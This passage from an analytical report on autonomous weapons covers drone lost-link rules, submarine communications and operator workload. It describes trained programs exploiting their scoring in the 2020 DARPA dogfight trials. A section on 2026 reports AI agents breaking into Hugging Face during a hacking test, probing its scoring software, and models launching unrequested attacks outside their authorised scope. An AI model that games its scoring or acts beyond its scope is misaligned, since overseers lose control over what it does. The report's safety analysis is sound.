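3. The link drops, and the operator can no longer see the vehicle or call off the attack.
4. The software keeps steering from the drone's own camera until the drone hits the vehicle.

An operator has chosen a particular vehicle, so the drone resembles a homing missile more than an autonomous weapon. The time without control is also short. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link one kilometre from the target will hit it 36 seconds later, but a child could walk up to the vehicle in that time. A strike that then harmed the child would be an error within parameters, because the drone hit what the operator had marked. If smoke hid the vehicle and the software started following a similar one beside it, the strike would be a departure from parameters,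 because the operator had approved only the first.

Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what its software does after losing sight of the target vehicle. The software could end the attack or fly the drone to where it last detected the vehicle. If it instead searches for any other vehicle of the same kind, it selects a target that no person chose.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that the problems of last-mile guidance are mostly limited to reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting. This is reasonable for a drone that follows a marked vehicle for half a minute, but less so for one that may choose a replacement target. They question the reliability of a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. Played as video, those frames would last less than ten hours. This comparison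 doesn't prove much, because well-chosen still images can be more varied than hours of film. Buyers would learn more by asking whether the images included snow, smoke, damaged vehicles and civilian vehicles.

### What Ukraine and Russia are using

Ukrainian companies sell last-mile guidance as a module for existing drones. TAF Drones says its module works when the link fails, under electronic warfare and against moving targets. The Fourth Law offers a similar product. These are manufacturers' claims, and they don't show how many units use the modules or how well the modules work in combat.

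Ukraine's long-range drones use a different kind of autonomy. They may fly hundreds of kilometres without an operator steering them, but people have chosen the port or refinery they are flying to. Ukraine launches many of these drones, and the governor of Russia's Leningrad region said air defences shot down more than 60 in a single attack in May 2026.

Russia's V2U is the clearest example of a drone said to choose targets itself. According to Sheehan, observers first saw it in 2024. It can identify targets and navigate without GPS by comparing the terrain with stored images. It may also be able to coordinate with other drones. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. Unlike Harpy, which looks for radar signals, a V2U has to recognise objects with a commercial camera.

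Sheehan also reports that seven V2Us attacked a civilian area together. The drones may have mistaken civilian objects for military ones, their crew may have given them too broad a target profile, or Russia may have meant to hit the area. Most of this information comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Ukrainian specialists can examine wreckage for cameras, processors and software, which show what a drone could do but not necessarily whether someone approved its last attack.

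### The claim of a 70–80% hit rate

Supporters of autonomous guidance often say it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures appear in a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, a Washington think tank. They do not come from a trial she ran, and there is no known published count of launches and hits behind them. It is unclear who measured the two rates, or whether anyone measured them under the same conditions. Wood and colleagues discuss the same kind of guidance but give no hit rates.

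The difference would matter a great deal if it were real. A force whose drones hit with probability $p$ needs an average of $1/p$ drones per hit, which is 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and fewer than 1.5 at the higher ones.

A hit rate depends on which drones it includes. Suppose 100 drones take off, jamming or faults stop 50 before the operator can mark a target, and 38 of the remaining 50 hit. The maker of the guidance could truthfully report a hit rate of 76% for those 50, while the unit that launched the drones would calculate 38% for all 100. Experienced crews may also receive new equipment first, and they would hit more often than other crews even without it.

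Even a reliable figure would leave out what the other drones hit. Guidance could make attacks safer for people nearby, since an unguided drone that loses its link may crash anywhere in front of it, but it could also make them more dangerous if the software sometimes steers accurately into the wrong vehicle. A useful trial would record where every drone came down.

### What a drone should do when it loses contact

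Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when its link fails. Each choice depends on different equipment and endangers different people.

| Response | What has to work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Navigation, software and enough fuel | The drone flies somewhere else, or reveals where its crew is |
| Land where it is | Engine shutdown, parachute or landing system | It brings explosives down among civilians, or the enemy captures it |
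| Continue to a preset target | Navigation | It strikes the wrong place, or the right place after the commander has changed their mind |
| Self-destruct | The trigger and the rule that starts it | Debris falls on people below, or the trigger works by accident |
| Attack whatever matches a target profile | Navigation, sensors and recognition software | It hits something its commander did not intend, and nobody can stop it |

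Short losses of contact are routine, and many drones circle until the link comes back. EFF's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* requires the American Shadow drone to stay inside its assigned airspace. If the drone leaves and its operator cannot intervene, the engine stops and a parachute opens. The system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground. This is sensible for a reconnaissance drone over a training range, but a parachute doesn't make a live warhead safe, as Zagreb showed.

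Self-destruction avoids leaving a live weapon on the ground, but the mechanism can fail. On the frigate USS *Halyburton*, an operator's headset cord pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct countdown, according to a Pentagon test report quoted by UAS Vision. Designers can require two separate actions to prevent this, but a drone that has lost contact must be able to start the countdown without its crew.

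The enemy also influences which rule applies, because it can choose when to jam the link. If a drone goes home or destroys itself when it loses contact, a cheap jammer can defeat it. Commanders who want their drones to survive jamming will therefore prefer the last-mile or fully autonomous option. Under those rules, the attack continues despite jamming, but the operator can't cancel it, even if the crew has just noticed civilians near the target.

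One compromise would let a drone that loses radio contact continue only if a person had already marked its target, and only for a few seconds. Otherwise it would circle and wait, then return if its navigation still worked. If its navigation had failed, a timer could end the mission. An uncrewed submarine may be out of contact for most of its patrol, so this rule would apply to nearly its whole mission.

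A clock can run without satellite signals, but it gives only loose protection. A drone that needs five hours to fly 1,000 km might have a time limit of five and a half hours to allow for headwinds. At the same speed, it could fly another 100 km in the extra half hour. The limit could not have protected Auvere, which is less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Planners can protect such places better by choosing a route that leaves more room for error. In May 2026, Estonia's defence minister asked Ukraine to keep its drones as far from NATO territory as possible. But a longer route uses more fuel and may cross more Russian air defences, and a target beside the border leaves little room for error on any route.

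## Trained software that went beyond its instructions

The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington ran software that engineers had written rule by rule, so the Navy could look for the mistake and correct it. Engineers make some newer software by reinforcement learning instead. A program tries actions in a simulator, and the engineers score the results and adjust the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Because they decide what earns points but not how the program should earn them, it can score well by doing something they would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

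A program that exploits a flaw in its scoring is working as trained, and so is every copy of it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that other safety-critical industries have long known that hazards can arise when no component has failed. With a mechanical fault, a part has stopped working as designed and a mechanic can replace it. The program may have no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers have to change the scoring and train it again, which can take weeks.

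Such behaviour can be either kind of unintended attack, depending on whether anyone set the limit. For example, flying too close to other aircraft is a departure if the program's engineers set a minimum distance, and an error within parameters if nobody did.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between eight teams whose programs flew simulated F-16s in close combat. A small company called Heron Systems won. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, and the pilot never fired a shot.

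According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. During training, human pilots are normally not allowed to make such head-on attacks or come within 500 feet of each other. U.S. Air Force training rules (2022) set the same 500-foot minimum for most daytime flights and a 1,000-foot minimum at night.

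The contest's scoring helps to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, give the formula. A program did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate per second of

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000$$

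where $d$ is the distance in feet. Outside that range the damage was zero.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, and one keeps the other in its sights. If it breaks off at about 1,230 feet, it does only half the damage it would do by holding on until 500 feet, when the two are 0.28 seconds from a collision. The formula neither adds nor deducts points for being closer than that. Training on this score therefore strongly rewards a program for flying almost to the point of collision and gives it no reward for leaving a safety margin.

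Lockheed's program also attacked head-on and beat a human pilot 5–0. It combined three smaller programs with a fourth that switched between them. The engineers rewarded one of the three programs for getting behind its opponent. They scored the other two without regard to the opponent's angle, and both learned to attack from every side.

A program may fly many simulated fights before it happens to do any damage, so engineers often add points for intermediate steps that experts consider good. The contest's organisers, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that such points are prone to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game".

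The tactic is not necessarily wrong in war. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* describes the 500-foot bubble as a training safety rule and says that pilots in real combat must consider what their adversary can do. An air force might also risk an uncrewed aircraft to destroy a crewed fighter. But a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, and a commander may need the aircraft for another mission. Someone should decide how many aircraft a victory is worth. If designers deduct nothing from the score for a collision, they make that decision without anyone having considered it.

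### Limits that the programs did know about

A program lost the fight if it flew below the contest's altitude limit of 1,000 feet, so Lockheed's engineers trained all three of the smaller programs with a penalty for flying lower than roughly 1,300 feet. The 13 versions that Pope and colleagues tested still broke the limit in 30 of 3,900 simulated fights, or about 0.8%. The version they entered in the final did not break it in any of its 300 test fights. Another finalist crashed three times on the last day.

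These programs departed from their parameters, because they crossed an explicit limit. A penalty in training makes a behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. The 0.8% rate is encouragingly low, although it would mean eight violations in every thousand flights.

Lockheed's engineers also found that the same program could behave differently on different computer chips. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, but the program issued 50 commands a second and the differences accumulated, sometimes turning a win into a loss. Rounding the numbers solved the problem. A program that a military tests on one computer may therefore behave differently when installed on another.

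### The X-62A flights of 2023

The X-62A is an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force modified so software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights with trained programs in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the software.

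This time the engineers did set a minimum distance. According to DefenseScoop (2024), they trained and tested the programs on the aircraft's flight limits, avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and the rules human pilots follow in combat training. The training and tests also covered when a program may fire and whether its line of fire is clear.

The simulations in which the programs consistently beat human pilots had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Some of those victories may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real aircraft. The engineers had to add structural limits later, before the live flights.

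The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, then let the software attack, and finally flew the aircraft nose-to-nose. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes an Air Force officer who said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the minimum in the training rules.

According to official accounts, the software stayed within its limits. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. They hadn't had to take over in 21 earlier test flights either. DARPA also said the software broke no training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

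These statements come from the organisations that ran the tests, and the results of the dogfights are classified. The number of flights is also small. A program that needed a pilot to take over on one flight in ten would still have an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover. The pilots switched between several programs, so the 21 flights did not all test the same software. The aircraft also has an automatic safety-trip system. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says this system lets engineers fly a program, retrain it and fly it again within hours. A count of pilot takeovers would leave out any occasion when the system activated before the pilot took over.

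### What later flights add

The X-62A continued these combat flights in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*, and in May that year the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft while software flew it. The most detailed public results come from five flights in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a separate limiter that checks commands before the aircraft carries them out. It works as follows:

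1. The limiter predicts where the aircraft would go if it immediately began a standard escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn.
2. It calculates $h$, the smallest margin to any limit along that path.
3. It combines the pilot's command $u_p$ with the escape command $u_e$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)u_p + \lambda u_e, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number that determines how sharply the limiter takes over. When the aircraft is far from every limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is one and the limiter has full control. The limiter returns control to the pilot as the aircraft moves away from the limit.

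The pilots tried to break the limits. In 14 tests, the limiter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted area, even when the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary. But the aircraft slightly exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the limiter's model predicted. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

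A separate limiter can therefore enforce some limits even when a pilot is trying to break them, which is stronger protection than a penalty in training. However, the pilot in these tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a similar limiter supervising a trained program, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Together the two studies make it likely that the approach would work on a trained program in flight, but neither included such a test.

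Like the self-destruct rule on the brigade's drifting munition, the limiter cannot enforce a boundary correctly if the aircraft's computed position is wrong.

### The story of the drone that killed its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who then led AI testing for the U.S. Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes vetoed an attack, which lost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When it lost points for this too, it destroyed the tower that relayed the vetoes. News outlets around the world reported the story as a real simulation.

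Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence that any military software has behaved this way.

The scenario correctly illustrates how a veto can lower the software's score when the scoring is badly designed. It also requires the software to have information about the operator and the tower and some way to attack them. Lockheed's dogfight program received data only about two aircraft, so it could not have learned to attack an operator.

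### General AI agents in 2026

General AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers, provide better evidence that trained systems can exceed their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

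The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's models tasks in a fully simulated environment and recorded whether they also attacked targets outside the task. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how often the public version would do the same. A comparison of two models also cannot establish a trend.

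OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The finding is notable because it came from the developer itself and went against its commercial interest.

Nobody had told Heron's program to keep 500 feet away, but someone had set a scope for these agents, and they acted outside it. Their actions resemble departures from parameters.

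### How far this applies to weapons

None of these agents controlled a weapon. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and these agents differ greatly from military software. A general agent can write and run software, so it has many ways to act outside its task, whereas Lockheed's program could move only the throttle and three flight controls. A weapon such as Harpy needs to match a radar signal, and engineers can program it to do so without reinforcement learning. They can also stop a trained program from learning after they have tested it, and a draft rule in the Geneva talks would prohibit weapons from changing their own parameters. A separate limiter can enforce the most important limits whatever the trained program does.

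The programs that made head-on attacks in 2020 were narrow too, with one task and four controls, yet they found a tactic that training rules for humans forbid. This happened because their score did not match what people wanted, and a weapon's software can have the same problem.

Combat would also differ greatly from a program's training. The 2020 simulator gave every program exact data about its opponent, with no sensor errors. DARPA's acting deputy director nevertheless said at the final that the tools were ready for weapons designers, which was optimistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even the X-62A does not provide real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air combat. A program that has behaved well under such limited conditions might not do so in combat.

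An enemy makes this worse because a program's behavior can depend on its opponent. In 100 fights against one opponent, a version of Lockheed's program won 43 more than it lost, but it won only 12 more against another. Pope and colleagues also mention that some opponents could force a program below the altitude floor. A weakness might appear in testing only once in a thousand flights, but an enemy who discovers it can try to trigger it on every flight and in every copy of the program.

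The 2026 incidents are good evidence that giving a trained system limits does not guarantee that it will keep to them, but weak evidence about how often a weapon would exceed its limits, because the software and tasks are so different. Militaries should use separate controls to enforce any limits that instruments can measure, such as altitude, area, time and the number of attacks.

Target choice is harder to limit this way. A limiter can compare an aircraft's position with a boundary, but no instrument measures whether a truck belongs to an army. Another recognition program could check the first, although the two might make the same mistakes. Much would then depend on the score the engineers used in training. Suppose a program gains one point for destroying an enemy vehicle and loses $K$ points for destroying a civilian one. If it estimates the probability that a vehicle is military as $p$,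 attacking raises its expected score whenever

$$p > \frac{K}{1+K}$$

If the engineers set $K$ at 9, the program learns to attack when it is more than 90% sure. If they set it at 1, it attacks when it is more than 50% sure, and if they forget the penalty, it attacks any vehicle that might be military. A mistaken attack under any of these settings would be an error within parameters if the vehicle matched the target profile. The commander who launches the weapon years later may never know which value of $K$ the engineers chose. Even a high value protects civilians only if $p$ is accurate, and the program's estimates are least reliable in conditions absent from its training.

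## Combat aircraft and submarines planned for the 2030s

During the X-62A's mock dogfights, safety pilots aboard could switch the software off. The United States and Australia are now buying combat aircraft with no cockpit and developing large uncrewed submarines, so people will have to supervise these remotely. In air combat, an operator may have only seconds to act, over a link that the enemy is trying to jam. Submarine operators usually have more time to decide, but the vessel may spend days where no radio message can reach it.

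### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jets that will accompany crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and missiles, and take risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. It expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force has not disclosed how many of each type it ordered.

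In September the Air Force named the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury and announced a target of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to the investment site Primary Ignition (*Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032*, 2026). If it had only about 150 by the end of 2029, it would need another 350 within three years. Congress also has to pay for them. GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics division that makes Vengeance, says it is building the aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans mature.

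Prototypes of both types have fired a missile. On 15 July 2026, a Fury launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a target that existed only as data. The aircraft's software received the target information, and a human operator then authorised the launch. According to Primary Ignition, the Air Force keeps a person in the loop by leaving the authority to release weapons with a human operator at all times. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a Vengeance fired the same type of missile from its internal bay in November. GA-ASI's announcement calls the launch a key milestone but does not name a target or report a hit. Earlier in the year, General Atomics' prototypes had stopped flying for a time after one crashed, according to *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (45eNord.ca, 2026).

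Australia has gone further in testing but has ordered far fewer aircraft. In July 2024 its defence industry minister said only that the government was still considering arming the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing builds there (Breaking Defense's *Aussie defense industry minister says Ghost Bat could carry lethal loads* (2024)). Seventeen months later, a Ghost Bat flying with Super Hornet fighters and an E-7, a crewed radar and command aircraft, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. After the target was handed over to the E-7, an operator aboard authorised the Ghost Bat to engage. The head of the air force described the test in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). He wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft but gave no date. At the same press conference, the minister announced A$1.4 billion for the programme,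 including six more aircraft of the current design and one of the next. The first production aircraft from an earlier order were due by the end of 2026.

These tests show that the aircraft can carry and fire a missile on a person's order. They took place on ranges where nobody was trying to kill the operator or, as far as published accounts show, jam the link. The Air Force has also not settled on the software that will fly the American aircraft in the 2030s. Six companies may compete to supply it, three have started work, and the Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force owns the software architecture, so it can move programs from one type of aircraft to another.

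This makes it easier to replace bad software, but it also allows a later version to change what an aircraft does when it loses contact. If Vengeance and Fury both run the main supplier's program, they could share a fault, as the ten identical missiles did in the earlier example, and buying two types of aircraft would then not protect against it.

### Ghost Shark and Orca

Ghost Shark is an electric submarine that Anduril builds in Australia. The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* estimates that at least one configuration is less than 12 metres long, whereas Australia's crewed submarines measure 78 metres. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025), the government announced a purchase worth A$1.7 billion. The minister said the first order was "in the dozens" but would not give a number. The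 navy received the first submarine in January 2026, according to N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne*.

In October 2026 the Australian government revealed that a Ghost Shark would be able to carry up to 12 sea mines, aerial drones for surveillance and attack, or equipment for special forces, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says unmanned submarine to carry mines, aerial drones*. The drones are Altius models made by Anduril, which has described their operator as both on and in the loop. They would carry explosive charges of up to four kilograms for use against small boats, antennas and sensors. Libertad Digital's *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark* (2026) gives their advertised range as 160 km to more than 440 km, depending on the version.

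Defense Daily reports that Anduril designed Ghost Shark to stay at sea for months and act as a "mothership" for other machines, an arrangement one of the company's executives called "autonomy controlling autonomy". Anduril's Australian head also says Ghost Shark will lay mines autonomously, accurately and safely. The company has not published trials that would let outsiders check this claim.

Officials have said much less about who would approve an attack. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), a press conference transcript, the minister, the head of the navy and Anduril's Australian chief discussed Ghost Shark's range, stealth and strike role, but none of them described what part a person would play in a strike. A general rule on approval would reveal less to an enemy than details of range and weapons, which are understandably kept secret. The Air Force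 has stated such a rule for its aircraft.

The US Navy's Orca, built by Boeing, is a larger submarine of the same kind. The Navy received the first one in December 2023 and wants it mainly for laying mines.

Mines complicate human control because a mine is itself an autonomous weapon. A submarine that lays one needs no software to recognise ships. It only has to reach the right place and release the mine, which then waits for a ship that matches its target profile. A person could approve every movement of the submarine without knowing which ship the mine would sink.

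### Seconds in the air

An uncrewed aircraft might detect a jet 60 km ahead while the two approach each other at a combined 2,000 km/h. If the commander wants a decision before they are 20 km apart, the operator has 72 seconds, slightly more than the Patriot crew had when it fired on the Tornado. If the jet first appears at 25 km, the operator has nine seconds. Within that time, the link has to deliver the information, the operator has to look at it, and the link has to return the answer.

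A drone's radio link is harder to jam when the drone flies near the crewed fighter controlling it. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the drone receives 100 times as much power from a fighter 20 km away as from an equal transmitter 200 km away. An enemy would need a closer or much stronger jammer. But the pilot then has to stay near the fight, which removes some of the protection the drone was meant to provide. The pilot also has to supervise the drone while flying their own aircraft.

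Military Machine's *ghost shark autonomous underwater drone* points out that an aircraft that loses its link can often regain it by climbing, while a deep submarine can't. Climbing works when a hill or the horizon blocks the signal. It works less well against a jammer, which may also have a clearer path to a higher aircraft, and it makes the aircraft easier to see on radar.

If the link stays down, the drone can withdraw, defend itself or continue. The American rule that a person must approve each weapon release implies that it cannot fire while the link is down. The side using it then loses the chance to fire a missile and may lose the drone. Commanders may accept this when they have a few drones and a crewed fighter beside each. The losses become more serious if they come to depend on hundreds of drones.

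### Why radio does not reach a submarine

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal's strength falls to about 37% of its starting value over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is roughly

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}} \text{ metres}$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. At one megahertz, the skin depth is 25 centimetres, and nothing usable remains ten metres down. At 20 kilohertz it is about 1.8 metres, so a very strong signal can still reach a submarine just below the surface. Navies broadcast at such frequencies from huge transmitters on land. The broadcasts carry little data, and a submarine has no room for an antenna that could answer in the same way.

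Sound travels much further under water, but only at about 1,500 metres per second. A message from 150 km away would take 100 seconds to arrive, if it could be heard at all, and an enemy with underwater microphones could hear it too. For a fast connection, the submarine must come close to the surface and put up an antenna, or release a buoy that does so. Radar or a patrol aircraft may then find it.

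Satellite navigation has the same limitation because its signals are also radio waves. A submerged submarine estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it travels. An error of 0.2% of the distance covered would put it 3 km off after 1,500 km. If it then laid mines 3 km from the intended channel, outside its permitted area, it would have departed from its parameters. Unlike a drone crash in the wrong country, the mistake might go unnoticed until a ship struck a mine. The submarine could correct its estimate by coming up for a satellite fix, but that carries the same risk as coming up for a message.

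### Seventy-eight hours without contact

In this hypothetical example, a navy sends an uncrewed submarine to attack two patrol boats and a radar mast in an enemy harbour. The submarine will launch loitering munitions from 160 km away. Its mission parameters specify the harbour, the launch time, four attacks, and target profiles for the boats and the mast.

- At hour 0, the submarine raises its antenna and receives final approval. Satellite pictures from that morning show the two boats at the quay and no civilian vessels nearby. The submarine dives.
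- At hour 20, a storm warning brings fishing boats into the harbour. Some are about as long as the patrol boats and have a similar outline.
- At hour 45, one patrol boat leaves. Officers at headquarters see both changes in new pictures.
- At hour 70, the two governments agree to a ceasefire that will begin at hour 76. Headquarters broadcasts a recall order, but the submarine is 100 metres down and doesn't receive it.
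- At hour 78, the submarine launches its munitions.

If one of the launched weapons hits the mast two hours after the ceasefire began, it has attacked the right object at the time its commander set. If another finds one patrol boat missing and dives at a fishing boat that matches the profile, it has also stayed within its limits. Both attacks are errors within parameters. Better recognition software might prevent the second, but it would not prevent the first, because that weapon identified its target correctly.

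The risk that an order is out of date grows with the time since the last contact. Suppose events that would make the commander cancel the attack occur once every 20 days on average. By the formula used earlier for the searching missile, the chance of at least one such event is about 15% after 78 hours and 78% after a month. For a missile with a 31-minute flight, like the anti-ship Tomahawk at full range, it would be 0.1%. The rate is unlikely to stay constant in a real war. It probably rises when governments are negotiating, which makes a long silence more dangerous then.

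Even if the submarine is out of contact throughout, the choice of weapon can restore some human control after launch. A munition flying at 120 km/h takes 80 minutes to cover 160 km, and it can use radio while it is in the air. It could send pictures to headquarters by satellite, and someone who knew about the ceasefire could call it off. Whether this works depends on jamming near the harbour and on whether the munition continues or breaks off its attack when it gets no answer.

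Mines, by contrast, lengthen the delay before an attack. A mine laid at hour 78 might wait for months, in addition to the time the submarine is out of contact. A timer that disables the mine would limit the wait, but once the mine is laid, a recall order to the submarine would not stop it.

The ethics paper *When robots rule the waves* accepts that civilian casualties may be easier to judge at sea than elsewhere, but argues that proportionality still looks very difficult for machines to assess. They would also have to weigh environmental damage and the deaths of enemy sailors, which may matter ethically even where the law does not require counting them. The harbour example suggests another reason for caution, because a submarine's most useful targets are often in ports and straits, where civilian traffic is heavier than in the open ocean.

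### One person supervising many vehicles

Before the missile test, an operator aboard an E-7 had controlled two Ghost Bats at once in a simulated combat mission. Under Murphy and Burke's staffing formula, two aircraft with one payload each would need five people. The simulated mission is a useful demonstration, but the Australian air force published no measurements of the operator's workload or mistakes. The Americans also intend one fighter to direct several drones, which would need less autonomy than planners had earlier envisioned, according to Defence Blog's *Future combat drone debuts at Beale AFB*. The reduced autonomy could leave the pilot with more work.

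The best-known field evidence on controlling larger numbers of vehicles comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of small drones and ground robots. At its final exercise, in November 2021, a single commander from one team directed a swarm of about 100 robots at an Army urban training site, assigning tasks to groups of robots instead of steering each one. Julie Adams and colleagues, who were part of that team, used an algorithm to estimate the commander's overall workload from five components, and also collected the commander's own ratings. They reported in 2023 that the estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

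The study concludes that one person can deploy 100 robots on realistic missions. This is a fair conclusion about assigning tasks to a swarm, but it does not show that one person can judge 100 possible attacks. A person could complete a mission without noticing that one robot had picked the wrong target. The results also come from one team at one exercise, without real weapons or an enemy trying to kill anyone.

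Approving attacks takes time for each one, and the delays grow faster than the number of vehicles. Suppose that each aircraft asks its operator for a decision every 200 seconds on average, and that a decision takes 20 seconds on average. With $n$ aircraft, the operator is busy for a share $\rho = n/10$ of the time. If requests arrive at random and decision times vary in the way that standard queueing models assume, the average wait before the operator turns to a new request is

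$$W = \frac{20\rho}{1-\rho} \text{ seconds}$$

The wait is 5 seconds with two aircraft, 20 seconds with five, and 80 seconds with eight, which is longer than the 72 seconds available in the example above. With ten aircraft, the queue never stops growing. Combat would lengthen the waits, because several aircraft are likely to meet the enemy at the same time.

If an operator spent five seconds on each decision instead of 20, eight aircraft would be manageable in theory, with an average wait of just over one second. But five seconds may be only enough to read the software's recommendation and agree with it. A claim that one person can supervise eight armed aircraft therefore means little without knowing how long that person spends on each attack and how many bad recommendations they catch. A trial could measure this by planting false targets among real ones, as the Army later did in training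 Patriot crews.

Submarines raise a different staffing problem. One person could easily supervise a dozen submarines that each make contact once a week, since they would seldom do so at the same time. The operator would have plenty of time but very little information, most of it hours or days old.

### The choice between contact and survival

If a weapon must contact its commander for permission to act, an enemy can jam the link or use the weapon's transmissions to locate it. A weapon that can act without contact avoids both problems, but its commander may be unable to recall it. *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), the Australian military's plan for such machines, proposes to defeat enemy systems partly by attacking their control systems and their perception of their surroundings. Australia has to expect an enemy to do the same to Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark.

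The case for silence is particularly strong for submarines, because a submarine loses most of its value once an enemy finds it. If each contact carried a 2% chance of discovery, a submarine that called in every day for 30 days would have a 45% chance of being found at least once, which few navies would accept.

But daily calls are a poor way to prevent a mistaken attack, because only the last one before the attack matters. A single call just before launch would add a 2% risk under the same assumption and account for every change in the harbour example. The risk would probably be higher in practice, since the enemy watches the waters near its own ports most closely, but it would still be much smaller than the risk from a month of daily calls. However, a submarine waiting for a passing ship cannot plan its call in advance, and the ship may be gone before anyone answers.

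Receiving is also safer than transmitting. A submarine that rises to antenna depth at set times and only receives could get a recall order without sending a signal that gives away its position. Headquarters would not know whether the order had arrived, and the submarine could not send a picture of its target. The commander could therefore cancel an attack because of a ceasefire, but would not learn from the submarine that its target was a fishing boat nobody else had seen.

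The remaining question is whether a submarine should attack if it receives no further messages. Under one rule, it attacks unless it receives a recall, so jamming cannot stop the attack but can block the recall. Under the other, it needs fresh permission to attack, so jamming protects the target. Navies will be tempted to use the first rule for the missions they consider most important, which are often the ones where a mistaken attack would do the most damage. The second rule makes more sense when the attack can wait or a ceasefire is possible. It would probably prevent some attacks that would have succeeded, and officers who prefer the first rule are right to count that as a disadvantage.

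Navies trust the captains of crewed submarines to operate out of contact for long periods, even though they too may miss news of a ceasefire. A captain can look through a periscope, see a harbour full of fishing boats and decide that the order no longer fits. A target profile does not allow for that decision. The Canadian Forces College paper *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels* claims that technology has already surpassed the need for human intervention, and that reluctance remains because these decisions may cause death or destruction. The first claim is too strong. Software can steer a submarine and release a weapon, but deciding whether an order still fits is a harder part of a captain's job.

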